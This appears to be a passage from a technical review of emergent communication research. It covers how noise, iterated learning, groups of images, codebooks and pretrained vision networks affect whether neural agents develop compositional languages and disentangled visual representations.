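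The proof holds only for attribute vectors. It assumes that the sender receives the factor values themselves and that the receiver decodes every message perfectly. To test images, Kuciński and colleagues used rendered scenes with four object colours and four shapes. The sender described each scene with two symbols from a vocabulary of five, and the receiver reported colour and shape through separate outputs. They trained 100 pairs of agents at each noise level.

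Average topographic similarity rose from 0.79 without noise to 0.87 at 10% noise, then fell at higher noise levels. Accuracy fell throughout as noise increased. At 16% noise, the 47 pairs that still achieved more than 90% accuracy had an average similarity of 0.96, so noise seems to help the agents that can cope with it and prevent others from learning a good code. With five symbols, the theorem still applies at any noise level below 80%, because it compares finished codes and doesn't account for how hard they are to learn.

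The best noise level also depended on the set-up. With eight symbols, noise levels up to 8% made no difference to similarity, which peaked at 0.88 with 24% noise. With four symbols, as many as there were colours or shapes, training was less stable and moderate noise had no clear benefit. Adding floor colour as a third factor lowered the scores overall, and they peaked at 8% noise. In one experiment, introducing 15% noise after 2,700 updates instead of 200 raised similarity from 0.85 to 0.90.

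The agents scored 0.79 without noise, whereas a random code would average no more than 0.2, so most of the structure came from other parts of the design. Kuciński and colleagues identify the receiver's two outputs as the strongest influence they studied. However, Korbak and colleagues' agents also had separate outputs for colour and shape, and they scored only 0.30 when trained on the full game alone. This is possibly because they chose their symbols one after another with a recurrent network, whereas the sender in the noise experiments chose each symbol independently. Korbak and colleagues' agents also had twice as many symbols as each factor had values, which left more room for irregular codes.

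The more regular codes did not extend reliably to unseen objects. When agents trained with 10% noise on 12 of the 16 combinations, their messages for the other four did not fit the pattern until after about 50 further updates on the full set of pictures. Kuciński and colleagues also warn that noise might have a different effect in less restricted settings. Agents with longer messages could protect them with an error-correcting code, which spreads each piece of information over several symbols and need not be compositional.

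### Short messages and different views

Bailey and colleagues review two other pressures that show why results from attribute vectors may not carry over to images. Mordatch and Abbeel (2017) gave agents symbolic inputs and rewarded them for reusing a small set of symbols, and their codes became more compositional. Luna and colleagues (2020) gave agents images and penalised them for using many different symbols and writing long messages, which made them worse at describing new combinations of colour and shape. Bailey and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the pressure to keep messages short, but the two studies also used different inputs and tasks.

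Giving the agents different views of the same object has worked better with images. Luna and colleagues obtained more compositional codes when sender and receiver saw the object in different positions or with slightly different brightness. In a 2023 image study, Feng and co-workers combined different views with separate noise on each agent's picture and reported better generalisation and higher topographic similarity. Different views discourage messages about position or brightness, but they do not by themselves reward naming shape. Asking the sender to describe several target images at once, as Carmeli and colleagues do, can also make it useful to name the properties the images share.

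### Passing the language to new learners

In iterated learning, each generation of agents learns from the previous generation's messages, which favours languages that are easy to learn. If every object has an arbitrary name, a new agent must memorise each one. In a compositional code, practice with red spheres also helps with red boxes. Patterns that new agents learn quickly should therefore survive, while exceptions should gradually disappear.

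Most of the evidence comes from agents given attribute vectors. Among the studies that Bailey and colleagues review, Ren and co-workers found it better to replace both sender and receiver than the receiver alone, and Li and Bowling found it better to replace all the receivers in a population at once than a few at a time. New receivers also learned the more compositional languages faster. In *On the Correspondence between Compositionality and Imitation in Emergent Neural Communication*, Cheng, Rita and Poibeau (2023) found that reinforcement learning led agents imitating several existing senders towards the more compositional of the available languages, probably because those were easier to learn. All these agents received colour and shape, or their equivalents, in separate slots, so a regular code was easy for a new learner from the start.

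When the input is images, which patterns a learner finds easy may depend on what its vision network extracts. Guo and colleagues used a number game to show that a language can become more regular over generations when the input is pictures, but their game had only one picture for each meaning. Bailey and colleagues cite a study in which Perkins found that iterated learning raised topographic similarity in image games, but accuracy on held-out objects sometimes fell as similarity rose.

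Ren, Galkin and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Compositional Generalization Using Iterated Learning and Simplicial Embeddings*, tested the idea on more varied images, but with a single network instead of two agents. Each image showed an object in a room, with ten possible colours each for the floor, wall and object, and eight possible object sizes. The network had to predict a weighted sum of these four factors for combinations it had never seen. It also had to learn to ignore the object's shape and orientation, which varied without affecting the answer.

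The network's internal representation takes the place of a message. A "simplicial embedding" divides it into groups of numbers and turns each group into probabilities that add up to 1. Each group resembles a position in a message, and its probabilities a choice among symbols. In every generation, a new network first learns to reproduce symbols drawn from its teacher's probabilities. It then trains on the prediction task and becomes the next teacher.

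Drawing the teacher's symbols at random filters out its uncertain choices. If the teacher is confident that red things get symbol 0 in the first group, the student sees the same symbol every time and learns it quickly. If the teacher is unsure about red squares, the student may see 0, then 1, then 2 for the same picture and learn no stable rule. Ren and colleagues argue that confident choices are more likely to belong to general patterns. They confirmed that students learned the confident choices faster. Performance fell substantially when the teacher always gave its most probable symbol, which removes the filter.

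Iterated learning and the simplicial embedding together improved predictions for unseen combinations, but neither alone did better than ordinary training. Using both also brought the representation closer to the true factors, as measured by topographic similarity. A network that had first learned those factors directly still did best.

This result supports one part of the theory, that repeated learning through discrete symbols can make a representation of images more regular. It does not show that two agents would develop a compositional language in the same way. The network had to predict a number that depended on all four factors in every picture, whereas a discrimination game often rewards agents for naming just one.

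In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026) used real photographs to train populations of agents that could both speak and listen. In each round, two agents saw the same set of photographs, and the speaker chose one of 100 symbols to identify the target. Each message was a single symbol, so it could not have separate parts. The listener learned both to find the target and to imitate the speaker's choice.

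With photographs of faces, ten such agents succeeded 97% of the time, and two agents shown the same scene chose the same symbol 83% of the time. When half the agents only spoke and the other half only listened, agreement between speakers fell to 14%, but the agents still succeeded 89% of the time because the listeners had learned each speaker's separate language. In another experiment, using patches of colour instead of photographs, new agents learned the most widely shared languages in about half as many rounds as the least shared ones.

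In the faces experiment, the agents shared words but did not have a separate word for each property. One symbol went with people who were smiling, young and blond, and another with older men with grey hair. These attributes tend to occur together in the photographs, so a single symbol for the combination was useful. Each message had only one symbol, so the agents could not combine a word for "smiling" with a word for "blond". Toquebiau and colleagues leave longer messages to future work.

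## Learning single concepts first from groups of images

If a sender sees a single picture of a blue circle and answers with symbol 7, the symbol may mean "blue", "circle", "blue circle" or that one picture. Distractors can rule out only the vaguer meanings. For example, "blue" is not enough to identify the target if a blue square is among the candidates. But "blue circle" never does worse than "blue", whatever the distractors, because everything that fits "blue circle" also fits "blue". A sender with enough symbols therefore never needs a word for "blue" alone.

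Now suppose the sender sees a blue circle and a blue square and must describe both with one message. "Blue" fits both, while "circle" and "blue circle" leave out the square. But two pictures can also share another feature by chance. With three possible horizontal positions, two random blue objects share one a third of the time, while twenty all share one only about once in a billion rounds.

In *Emergent Communication of Generalizations*, Mu and Goodman (2021) compared three games. In the reference game, the sender describes one target. In the set reference game, it describes several targets that fit the same concept, and both agents see the same pictures. In the concept game, each agent sees different pictures of the concept, so a message that only encodes the sender's pixels doesn't help the receiver. The sender averages the vectors of its targets, does the same for its distractors, and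 writes a message from the two averages. The receiver then judges each candidate separately. The pictures were coloured shapes generated by ShapeWorld and photographs of birds.

The games with sets produced much more systematic languages on several measures, with adjusted mutual information as high as 0.66, though a holistic code can also score well on that measure. In a separate test, Mu and Goodman tried to rebuild the message for a combined concept from the messages for its components, and found the languages only partly compositional. Some agents used only colour.

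### A codebook of single concepts

At the ICLR conference in 2025, Carmeli and colleagues presented a method that teaches single concepts before combinations. One of their five datasets is made up of the ShapeWorld pictures they had earlier used to test concept best matching. Its 17 concepts are five shapes, six colours, three horizontal positions and three vertical positions, which give 270 combinations.

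In the first training step, the sender sees 20 pictures that share one concept, such as "blue", and sends one word. The receiver sees one picture that fits the concept and 20 distractors that don't, so guessing would succeed about 5% of the time. The picture that fits doesn't have to be one the sender saw. Unlike in Mu and Goodman's games, the sender sees no distractors.

The words come from a codebook, which here is a list of 17 vectors. The sender averages the vectors of its 20 pictures, and its network turns the result into a vector $z$. The program then replaces $z$ with the nearest vector in the codebook, $w_k$, where

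$$k = \arg\min_j \|z - w_j\|^2.$$

As with straight-through Gumbel-softmax, training treats this replacement as if it had changed nothing, so the gradient can pass from the receiver to the sender. The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_t + \beta_1\big(\|\mathrm{sg}[z] - w\|^2 + \beta_2\,\|z - \mathrm{sg}[w]\|^2\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_t$ penalises wrong choices by the receiver, and $\mathrm{sg}$ ("stop gradient") marks a quantity that is treated as fixed during training. The first squared distance moves the word towards the sender's vector, and the second moves the sender's vector towards the word. Together they encourage the sender's vectors to form a tight cluster around each word. Carmeli and colleagues set both weights to 1 and found that smaller values made little difference. If a word falls out of use, the training procedure moves it closer to the vectors the sender is currently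 producing.

An idealised case shows why groups help. Suppose the encoder represents a blue circle as the sum of a vector for its colour and a vector for its shape, $c_{\text{blue}} + s_{\text{circle}}$. Averaging over blue objects of every shape gives $c_{\text{blue}} + \bar{s}$, where $\bar{s}$ is the average shape vector. The shape part is the same for every colour, so only the colour part distinguishes the word for "blue" from the word for "red". If colour and shape vary in perpendicular directions, a blue circle will be closer to the word for "blue" than to the words for other colours, and closer to the word for "circle" than to the words for other shapes.

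The second training step uses this property by having the sender send the four nearest words in the codebook instead of one. Their order reflects only how close each word was, so the message is in effect an unordered set. In the main experiments the sender still sees 20 pictures, which now have the same values for all four factors. The agents train on 203 of the 270 combinations, and 34 others are kept for the final test.

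The receiver gets the words as vectors, although an index such as "word 12" would identify them just as well. Unlike arbitrary symbols, vectors can also show the receiver that two words are similar. Carmeli and colleagues leave sending indices to future work. In *Towards Test-Time Adaptation for Emergent Language under Complexity Shifts* (2026), the sender practises with itself using the vectors from a codebook, then exchanges only indices with a receiver.

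### Shapes, digits and photographs

The table gives the accuracy and the concept best matching score on test combinations. Besides images, Carmeli and colleagues used attribute vectors and QR codes for 100,000 imaginary objects, each with five attributes such as colour and material.

| Input | Both steps | First step only | Second step only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured shapes | 99%, 1.00 | 81%, 1.00 | 26%, 0.47 |
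| Pairs of handwritten digits | 81%, 0.95 | 89%, 0.96 | 41%, 0.58 |
| Photographs from COCO | 65%, 0.64 | – | 63%, 0.58 |
| Attribute vectors | 100%, 1.00 | 100%, 1.00 | 25%, 0.25 |
| QR codes | 95%, 0.17 | 48%, 0.52 | 98%, 0.17 |

For the coloured shapes, the first step gave the sender a perfect vocabulary. It could describe a picture with four correct words even though it had only sent one at a time before. Since the messages were right, the 19% error rate must come from the receiver, which had never read a message of more than one word. Further training almost eliminated these errors.

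Without the first step, the agents had the same codebook size, the same message length and the same groups of 20 pictures, but they failed at both the game and the language. The matching score of 0.47 makes that language look better than it was. Its context independence was only 0.13, compared with 1.00 after both steps. (The best method of Bogin, Geva and Berant had reached 0.40 in a game with two factors.)

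The test combinations may not have been entirely new to the sender. Carmeli and colleagues kept them out of the second step, but they split the pictures for the first step at random. In that first step, the sender may therefore have seen a blue circle in the top left corner among the blue things, although it had never had to describe that combination in full.

Carmeli and colleagues argue that groups of targets are probably necessary for a compositional code but not sufficient, and cite Mu and Goodman's 0.66 as evidence. That figure is weak support, because when they trained their own agents in a game like Mu and Goodman's, adjusted mutual information on the shapes was only 0.63 although concept best matching was 0.91. Word order may explain part of the gap, since adjusted mutual information counts the same words in a different order as a different message. In one run of the main game, the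 agents used 192 different messages for 34 combinations, yet every word matched its concept, so the extra messages must have been the same words reordered.

Carmeli and colleagues provide better evidence by testing two other ways of producing discrete messages with the same groups. When each message had to convey a single concept from the shape pictures, Gumbel-softmax scored 0.57 on concept best matching and a method that rounds the sender's vector to binary digits scored 0.77, compared with 1.00 for the codebook. Neither Gumbel-softmax nor the rounding method benefited consistently from learning single concepts first.

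The agents did slightly better on pairs of digits before the second step than after it. Carmeli and colleagues attribute this partly to the difficulty of reducing the game loss and the codebook loss together. The message format also limits the sender, which cannot use the same word twice and so has no proper way to describe "11". The words are also unordered, so a message cannot show which of two digits is on the left.

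The photographs gave much weaker results, even though the vision network was pretrained. In the first step, each photograph contained one labelled object from 80 categories, and the agents reached 83% accuracy and a matching score of 0.86. In the second step, the target photographs contained two objects, such as a cat and a banana. Learning single objects first improved accuracy by only two percentage points and the matching score by 0.06, on just 26 test combinations. The binary method had similar accuracy and a higher matching score (0.75). Carmeli and colleagues point out that the photographs in the two steps differed greatly, as a giraffe alone on a plain differs from a cup beside a laptop.

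### One target instead of several

Carmeli and colleagues also varied the number of targets in the first step. With attribute vectors, using one target instead of two reduced the codebook agents' compositionality scores to nearly random levels, while their accuracy fell only slightly. For the other two methods, accuracy rose as the number of targets fell. On the shapes and digits, every compositionality score also dropped substantially with fewer targets. A sender that sees only one object cannot tell which of its properties the round is about, but it can still help the receiver by conveying details of that object.

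Groups matter less in the second step. When the sender described a single shape picture instead of 20 matching ones, accuracy fell from 99% to 70% and concept best matching from 1.00 to 0.88. Most words still matched their concepts, but part of the near-perfect result depended on averaging away the differences between pictures. With photographs, using a single target made the agents better at finding it, raising accuracy from 65% to 92%, but worse at naming what was in it, lowering the matching score from 0.64 to 0.36.

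### Attributes hidden in QR codes

A QR code is a square grid of black and white cells that stores text. In Carmeli and colleagues' images, the text was five words, such as "circle red massive classic ceramic". A phone could read all five attributes from the image, but no part of the grid looks red or circular. Changing one word also changes cells elsewhere, because the grid includes error-correcting data calculated from the text.

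Agents that trained only on the full descriptions identified 98% of the new QR codes among 20 distractors. Their adjusted mutual information was 0.94, so nearly every combination had its own consistent message. But their concept best matching score was 0.17, which is about what chance would give. With 50 words and 50 concepts, a random word and concept coincide in about a tenth of the messages that use the word, and the algorithm picks the pairings that coincide most often. Carmeli and colleagues give an example from agents that had trained on both steps and scored equally low. The message for "circle red massive classic ceramic" was "37 1 32 43 38". Replacing "ceramic" with "leather" changed it to "13 27 25 34 36", which shares no words with the first.

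Agents can therefore use images that contain every attribute to tell new objects apart without giving any attribute its own word. They could also win this game easily by hashing the image, since each combination had only one QR code and both agents saw the same one.

Visible structure alone was not enough either. With attribute vectors, which present the same five attributes in separate slots, agents that used Gumbel-softmax and trained only on full descriptions reached 99% accuracy but a matching score of 0.23. When agents learned single concepts first, they developed a perfect code with attribute vectors but not with QR codes.

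Even so, the QR agents learned something from the groups. Before the second step, their matching score was 0.52, well above chance, and their accuracy was 48%. The second step doubled their accuracy but reduced their matching score to 0.17. The agents started with partly meaningful words but stopped using them when training rewarded identifying whole objects.

### Whether the groups supply the factors

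One could object that this method still supplies the experimenter's factors, because the experimenter uses the list of attributes to group the pictures instead of giving it to the sender. In the earlier world of four objects, grouping a red box with a red sphere isolates "red", while grouping a red box with a blue sphere would isolate "match". With enough groups of the second kind, the same procedure might well teach agents a word for matching, though Carmeli and colleagues did not try this.

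Their QR codes come close to such a test. In the game where both agents saw 20 targets and 20 distractors, agents learned single-word messages for the 50 hidden concepts with 93% accuracy and a matching score of 0.89. The agents sorted the grids into triangles and circles, which nobody would do by looking at them, because the experimenter had grouped them that way.

Carmeli and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They call the source of the groups an "Oracle" and write that its supervision "directs the network in extracting concepts of interest to the Oracle". They also say that the method assumes the data are organised by a basic set of concepts.

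The codebook's size is another hint, because it equals the number of concepts. Tests with single digits suggest that this match is helpful but not essential. When the codebook had 20 words for ten digits and the procedure kept bringing unused words back into use, accuracy stayed at nearly 100%, but concept best matching fell to 0.67 because many digits had more than one word. Without that procedure, a 20-word codebook gave a perfect code and left ten words unused. But a 15-word codebook started badly, and the agents used only four words and were right 34% of the time.

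The message length also gives the agents a hint about the number of factors. The codebook sender cannot end a message on its own, so the experimenter sets the length at four words for the shapes, two for the digits and five for the attribute vectors. Accuracy and compositionality both peaked at these lengths and declined with longer messages. Carmeli and colleagues suggest choosing the length by performance on validation data, which would remove the hint if all descriptions had the same length.

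Of these three kinds of help, the groups that isolate one concept at a time must account for most of the improvement. The agents that skipped the first step lacked these groups and scored 26% on the shapes, even though they had the right codebook size and message length. But the groups were not sufficient by themselves, since Gumbel-softmax agents had them too.

An attribute vector helps the sender more than a group of images does, because it gives the value of every factor separately in every round, including the test. A group shows only that some pictures have something in common, so the encoder must still learn which pixels make an object blue. After training, the sender can describe a single new picture without a group, though less accurately.

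Research on disentanglement offers a way to judge how strong this help is. In *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019) studied "match pairing", in which a network learns from pairs of images that share a known factor, such as two people wearing the same glasses. They class it as weaker supervision than labels because it specifies which factor the images share but not its value. Carmeli and colleagues did not tell their agents even which factor was shared, but their groups were larger and more selective than pairs.

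Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, proved that pairs of images can be enough to separate the underlying factors, even without labels for which factors each pair shares. The theorem assumes continuous factors, a smooth and reversible rendering function, and a known number of factors that differ within each pair. It also requires that, for every factor, there can be two pairs for which it is the only factor held constant in both. For example, if one pair shares colour and shape and another shares colour and position, only colour is constant in both. Under these conditions, any model of the same form that reproduces the pairs must separate the true factors, which cannot be guaranteed from single images. In experiments with more than 15,000 models, training on such pairs also reliably produced disentangled representations when the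 number of differing factors was unknown.

Groups that share exactly one concept therefore give more help than the theory requires, and an experimenter may not always have to supply the groups. For instance, two neighbouring frames of a video usually differ in only a few factors, such as the angle of a robot's arm. Agents that learned from such pairs would learn as factors whatever tends to change separately in the world they observe. Carmeli and colleagues leave for future work how the sender could group similar images by itself.

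## Whether separated visual features come before communication or result from it

When a sender learns a word for "blue" from a group of blue things, its vision network and its vocabulary change together, so the trained agent does not show which came first. One possibility is that agents must separate visual features before they can name them, as Lazaridou and colleagues concluded from their probes in 2018. They linked this conclusion to a hypothesis by Kenny Smith and co-workers (2003) that structured language is most likely to emerge among agents that perceive the world as structured. The other possibility is that the need to communicate makes the vision network separate the features. The 2018 probes are consistent with both possibilities because they examined networks that the game had already trained.

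Much also depends on whether "separated" means that a linear probe can read every factor, or that every factor has its own number. A common disentanglement score, the mutual information gap (MIG), tests for one number per factor. For each factor $v_k$, it takes the number that is most informative about the factor, $z^{(1)}$, and subtracts the information in the runner-up, $z^{(2)}$:

$$\text{MIG} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{I(z^{(1)};v_k) - I(z^{(2)};v_k)}{H(v_k)}.$$

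In the earlier example, a 45° rotation mixes brightness and position. The two new numbers are equally informative about brightness, and equally informative about position, so the MIG is 0, although a linear probe still recovers both factors.

### Separating factors with a penalty or with a message

Xu and colleagues compared two ways of pushing a network towards separate factors. One was the β-VAE, an autoencoder that puts a price on information. Its encoder turns an image $x$ into a short list of numbers $z$, but gives each number as a bell-shaped range instead of an exact value. The decoder redraws the image from a random sample out of those ranges. Training maximises

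$$\mathbb{E}[\log p(x\mid z)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term rewards accurate redrawing. The second measures how far the ranges depart from the standard normal distribution, which they would match if they carried no information about the image. Researchers hoped that a large weight $\beta$ would make the network represent each factor with its own number. A variant, the β-TCVAE, applies $\beta$ only to the statistical dependence among the numbers.

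The alternative was a reconstruction game, in which an autoencoder's middle layer is a message of up to ten symbols. Xu and colleagues trained the autoencoder with straight-through Gumbel-softmax. The results do not directly apply to discrimination games, which agents can win by sending a hash of the image.

Xu and colleagues trained all the networks without labels on 10% of the factor combinations in two datasets, MPI3D-Real (the robot-arm photographs) and dSprites. The dSprites images show flat shapes that vary in five factors: three shapes, six sizes, ten rotations, and 32 horizontal and 32 vertical positions. The researchers then froze the networks, trained linear readouts on 100, 500 or 1,000 labelled images to recover the factors, and tested the readouts on the other 90% of the combinations. They did this at three places in each network: the output of the vision network, the middle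 layer, and the input to the part of the decoder that draws the image.

With 500 labels, the results on new dSprites combinations were as follows. Accuracy applies to factors treated as categories, such as shape, and $R^2$, where 1 is perfect, applies to factors treated as quantities, such as position. The β-VAE is the version with $\beta = 0$.

| Where the readout is attached | β-VAE, accuracy | β-VAE, $R^2$ | Message, accuracy | Message, $R^2$ |
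|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision network's output | 84.3% | 0.84 | 90.6% | 0.85 |
| Middle layer (numbers or symbols) | 71.0% | 0.63 | 38.8% | 0.10 |
| After decoding the middle layer | 97.9% | 0.74 | 99.9% | 0.98 |

The representation decoded from the message was the best of the six on both measures. The symbols themselves were the worst, because a linear readout can extract little from arbitrary symbols whose meaning may depend on their neighbours. A more flexible readout, made of decision trees, still generalised poorly from the symbols, with 97% accuracy for the 500 labelled images but only 55% for new combinations.

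A β-VAE with $\beta = 0$ has no pressure to disentangle, and it was usually the best β-VAE. Raising $\beta$ improved the disentanglement scores on dSprites but made the readouts worse on new combinations. On MPI3D-Real, moderate values of $\beta$ usually gave the highest disentanglement scores, but these did not come with better generalisation either. One possible reason is that a strong penalty on information removes details such as small rotations, which a readout cannot recover from any image. *Support Operation Factorization* (2026) cites later work in which even well-disentangled representations failed on new combinations.

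The table also shows that, at the output of the vision network, the message-based autoencoder was only a little better than the β-VAE, and for quantities the two were almost equal. The difference was large only after the receiver had processed the message. Communication therefore did little to reorganise what the sender's vision network extracted, but it led the receiver to build a representation from which the factors were easy to read.

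Much of that advantage depends on using a linear readout. When Xu and colleagues used decision trees instead, the $R^2$ of the decoded representations went from 0.98 to 0.96 for the message and from 0.74 to 0.88 for the β-VAE. The β-VAE's decoder evidently held much information that a linear readout could not recover.

The test of new combinations was also fairly easy. Because the researchers chose the 10% at random, every shape appeared at every size in about 1,000 training images. An image from the middle of every range has 80 close neighbours that show the same shape and differ by at most one step in size, rotation and each coordinate. The chance that training included at least one of them is 99.98%. Describing such an image is much easier than describing a blue box after seeing no blue boxes. The readouts did almost exactly as well on new combinations as on unlabelled images that the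 network had already seen (99.94% and 99.99% for the decoded message), so the experiment mainly measures how few labels a readout needs.

The messages also did not have to be compositional in the usual sense. A sender could describe any MPI3D image with seven symbols, one for each factor, from a vocabulary of 40. Xu and colleagues note that their networks did not learn this code. The networks nearly always used the maximum message length, and topographic similarity was only weakly related to generalisation. A message of ten symbols from a vocabulary of 256 can carry 80 bits, while identifying one of the 184,320 dSprites images takes fewer than 18. Larger capacities generally helped, as did sampling symbols according to their probabilities instead of always sending the most probable one.

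### Disentanglement in a discrimination game

In *Visual Referential Games Further the Emergence of Disentangled Representations*, Denamganaï, Missaoui and Walker (2023) tested whether a discrimination game can separate visual features too. They rebuilt Choi and colleagues' same-or-different game with 250 images, combining five shapes, five colours and ten viewpoints. In half the rounds, the two agents' pictures showed the same object, possibly from different viewpoints. Unlike Choi and colleagues, they did not select pairs that differed only in colour or only in shape. Messages had up to ten symbols from a vocabulary of ten, and the two agents shared one vision network.

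The researchers compared this network with FactorVAE, which, like the β-TCVAE, penalises dependence among the numbers in the middle layer. Agents trained with the obverter method scored higher than FactorVAE on several disentanglement measures, including MIG, even after the researchers tuned FactorVAE's penalty.

This is weaker evidence for the communication-first account than it looks, because the game gave the agents information that FactorVAE never received. In every round, the training signal revealed whether two pictures showed the same object. Pictures of one object share colour and shape but differ in viewpoint, which resembles the match pairing that Shu and colleagues class as weak supervision. Training on these pairs could have separated viewpoint from the other factors without any messages. The comparison did not test the same network judging pairs of pictures directly, so we don't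 know how much communication contributed.

Which agents were the most disentangled also depended on the measure. In some runs, the researchers replaced the agents' own messages with a ready-made compositional language. MIG was highest when the agents invented their language, while the other two disentanglement scores were highest with the ready-made one. The researchers also tested dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Adding it before the listener's decision raised one score but lowered MIG, so some of the differences between agents reflect ordinary details of the network that have nothing to do with language.

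If vision and language develop their structure together, agents with more disentangled vision should have more compositional messages. To check this, Denamganaï and colleagues also applied the MIG formula to messages, treating each position as one number. This is stricter than positional disentanglement. A language that names colour in a single position and does not encode shape scores 1, the maximum, on positional disentanglement if positions that never change are left out. It scores 0.5 under the MIG formula, which averages over both factors, because shape contributes nothing.

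High MIG in the vision network did not coincide with high message scores on either version. Denamganaï and colleagues also measured correlations between disentanglement, compositionality and success on unseen colour–shape pairs at 20 points during training. Some were statistically significant, but these were positive at some points and negative at others. They call these results inconclusive. Listeners trained on the ready-made compositional language also did worse on unseen pairs than on familiar ones, so compositional messages were not enough to make listeners perform equally well on both.

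### Influence in both directions

*Mutual Influence between Language and Perception in Multi-Agent Communication Games* (Ohmer, Marino and colleagues, 2021) froze the vision network to study how perception affects language, and trained it to study how language affects perception. The images showed 64 objects, one for each combination of four colours, four sizes and four shapes, in rooms with varying floors and walls. The receiver chose among three candidates, and saw a different picture of the target from the sender's. Messages had three symbols from a vocabulary of four, enough to give each object its own message.

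Before the game, the researchers trained the vision networks to classify the 64 objects, and changed the labels to create biases. To create a colour bias, for example, they gave the correct label for a tiny red cylinder 40% of the weight and divided the remaining 60% among the other 15 red objects. The network then represented red objects as similar to each other. Other networks had a bias for size, shape, or all three attributes. An unmodified network already had a strong colour bias.

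The researchers then froze these networks and trained 20 pairs of agents with each. The first column of results below gives the correlation between how similar the network's representations of two objects are and how many attributes the objects share. The last column gives how much a message reduces uncertainty about an attribute, averaged over the three attributes, where 1 means the message removes all uncertainty.

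| Vision of both agents | Match with all three attributes | Receiver picks the target | Information in messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.44 | 95.9% | 0.68 |
| Colour bias | 0.44 | 92.9% | 0.60 |
| Size bias | 0.44 | 91.4% | 0.53 |
| Shape bias | 0.44 | 93.9% | 0.60 |
| Bias for all three | 0.68 | 96.8% | 0.74 |

Agents mostly described what their vision networks emphasised. Messages removed an average of 87% of the uncertainty about attributes with a bias, compared with 47% for the others. The pattern persisted with a larger vocabulary and more distractors. The sender's bias had more influence than the receiver's.

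All five networks classified the objects with more than 97% accuracy using a single linear layer on top of the same numbers that the agents received. Colour, size and shape were therefore easy to recover in every condition, yet the agents often left some of them out of their messages. The agents tended to name the factors that changed the representation most.

To test how language influences perception, Ohmer and colleagues let the vision networks change during the game. An agent with unmodified vision became more sensitive to whatever its partner's messages described. If the partner had a shape bias, for example, the agent represented shape better and its colour bias weakened. The match with all three attributes rose from 0.44 to an average of 0.52 when a receiver learned an existing language, and to 0.54 when it developed a new language with a sender. Senders improved slightly more.

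However, the agents kept training on the 64-way classification task throughout. When Ohmer and colleagues removed that task and its labels, the vision network still shifted towards the attributes in the messages, but the overall match no longer improved. Messages distinguished fewer objects than the classification task did, so the game alone did not require the network to represent everything.

The correlation in this study also cannot show whether each factor has its own number in the representation. Rotating the representation can mix the factors across its numbers, but it leaves the similarities between objects unchanged, so the score would be the same.

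Lazaridou and colleagues had already found signs that communication affects vision. Their two agents shared no weights, but their final visual representations had correlations of 0.62 to 0.85 in successful games, compared with 0.15 when communication failed. However, two agents can agree on features that match none of the experimenter's factors, as the agents that communicated about noise did.

### The choice of vision network

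Many experimenters use a pretrained vision network instead of training one during the game. The choice of network affects the results even when the network never changes. *Influence of image encoders and image features transformations in emergent communication* (Vanderplaetse, Dupont and Siebert, 2024) compared ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 on pictures of two shapes in one of four spatial relations. There were 20 candidates, and the test used combinations that the agents had not seen in training.

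The agents received the features in three ways. The first averaged the features over the whole image, which discards most of the information about where things are. The second flattened them into one long list, which keeps that information. The third used the same list, but the agents' next layer initially copied each feature to its own unit instead of mixing the features with random weights. Topographic similarity here is measured against the labelled shapes and relation.

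| Features | ResNet-18, accuracy | ResNet-18, topographic similarity | ResNet-50, accuracy | ResNet-50, topographic similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged | 19.5% | 0.23 | 53.6% | 0.30 |
| Flattened | 33.9% | 0.14 | 30.5% | 0.05 |
| Flattened, next layer starts by copying | 61.9% | 0.26 | 60.9% | 0.10 |

The last two rows use identical flattened features, so any probe would get the same results from both. Yet changing only the starting weights of the next layer almost doubled accuracy. The information agents can use depends on how easily training finds it, which a probe on the frozen features does not measure. With ResNet-50, averaged features also gave by far the most structure, as measured by topographic similarity, but not the highest accuracy.

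The vision network may matter less when messages are short, because the limit is then the message rather than the vision. In Kaszyński's physics games, video-trained features had an advantage for collisions when there were four senders. With two senders, and so half as many symbols, there was no detectable difference between the networks.

Two agents may also see the world differently. When Ohmer and colleagues paired an agent whose vision emphasised all three attributes with one whose vision emphasised colour, the messages were mainly about colour. *Emergent Communication between Heterogeneous Visual Agents through Decentralized Learning* (May 2026) studied such differences with photographs and frozen vision networks. Its agents received no reward for being understood. In each round, one agent proposed a five-symbol caption for a photograph, and the other either accepted it or kept its own.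 The probability of accepting was

$$r = \min\left(1, \frac{p(h \mid c^*)}{p(h \mid c)}\right),$$

where $h$ is the listener's own visual representation of the photograph, $c^*$ the proposed caption and $c$ the listener's caption. A proposal was thus more likely to survive if it suited what the listener saw. The last column below shows how often an agent could match a photograph with the other agent's caption for it, out of ten captions.

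| Vision networks | Similarity of the networks | Similarity of the two languages | Correct caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical DINOv2 networks | 1.00 | 0.94 | 92% |
| Larger and smaller DINOv2 | 0.42 | 0.87 | 88% |
| Larger DINOv2 and MAE | 0.07 | 0.67 | 59% |

The agents with two sizes of DINOv2 shared 39% fewer captions than the identical pair, but each shared caption covered a similarly narrow range of pictures. When one agent used DINOv2 and the other used MAE, a network trained to fill in missing parts of images, the shared captions were far fewer and vaguer, and they suited one agent better. The DINOv2 agent found the MAE agent's caption 70% of the time, while the MAE agent found the DINOv2 agent's caption only 48% of the time. The study used just three runs per condition and did not test whether the captions had meaningful parts. It shows that common words can form between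 different visual systems, though they convey less when the systems differ more.

### Which account survives

Kaszyński's results make it hard to maintain the strict vision-first account, which says that each factor needs its own number in the visual features before agents can name it. The senders used frozen DINOv2 features, which nobody had trained to represent friction or elasticity separately. With two senders, 54% of 80 runs produced messages in which different positions encoded different properties. Blanking one position reduced accuracy on its own property by about 15% and on the others by less than 3%. Since DINOv2 could not change, the separation must have happened between its output and the message.

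Those senders had help from their earlier training in comparing the properties. *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* (2025) removes that help. It extends the reconstruction game of Xu and colleagues with a pretrained, frozen variational autoencoder that both encodes and draws the images. The receiver redraws the image after every symbol, so early symbols have to be useful on their own. New senders learn to produce the same final picture as their predecessors but may use different messages. These two pressures and a third, towards more varied messages, raised topographic similarity on MPI3D and on rendered rooms. The messages became more regular even though the visual features stayed the same.

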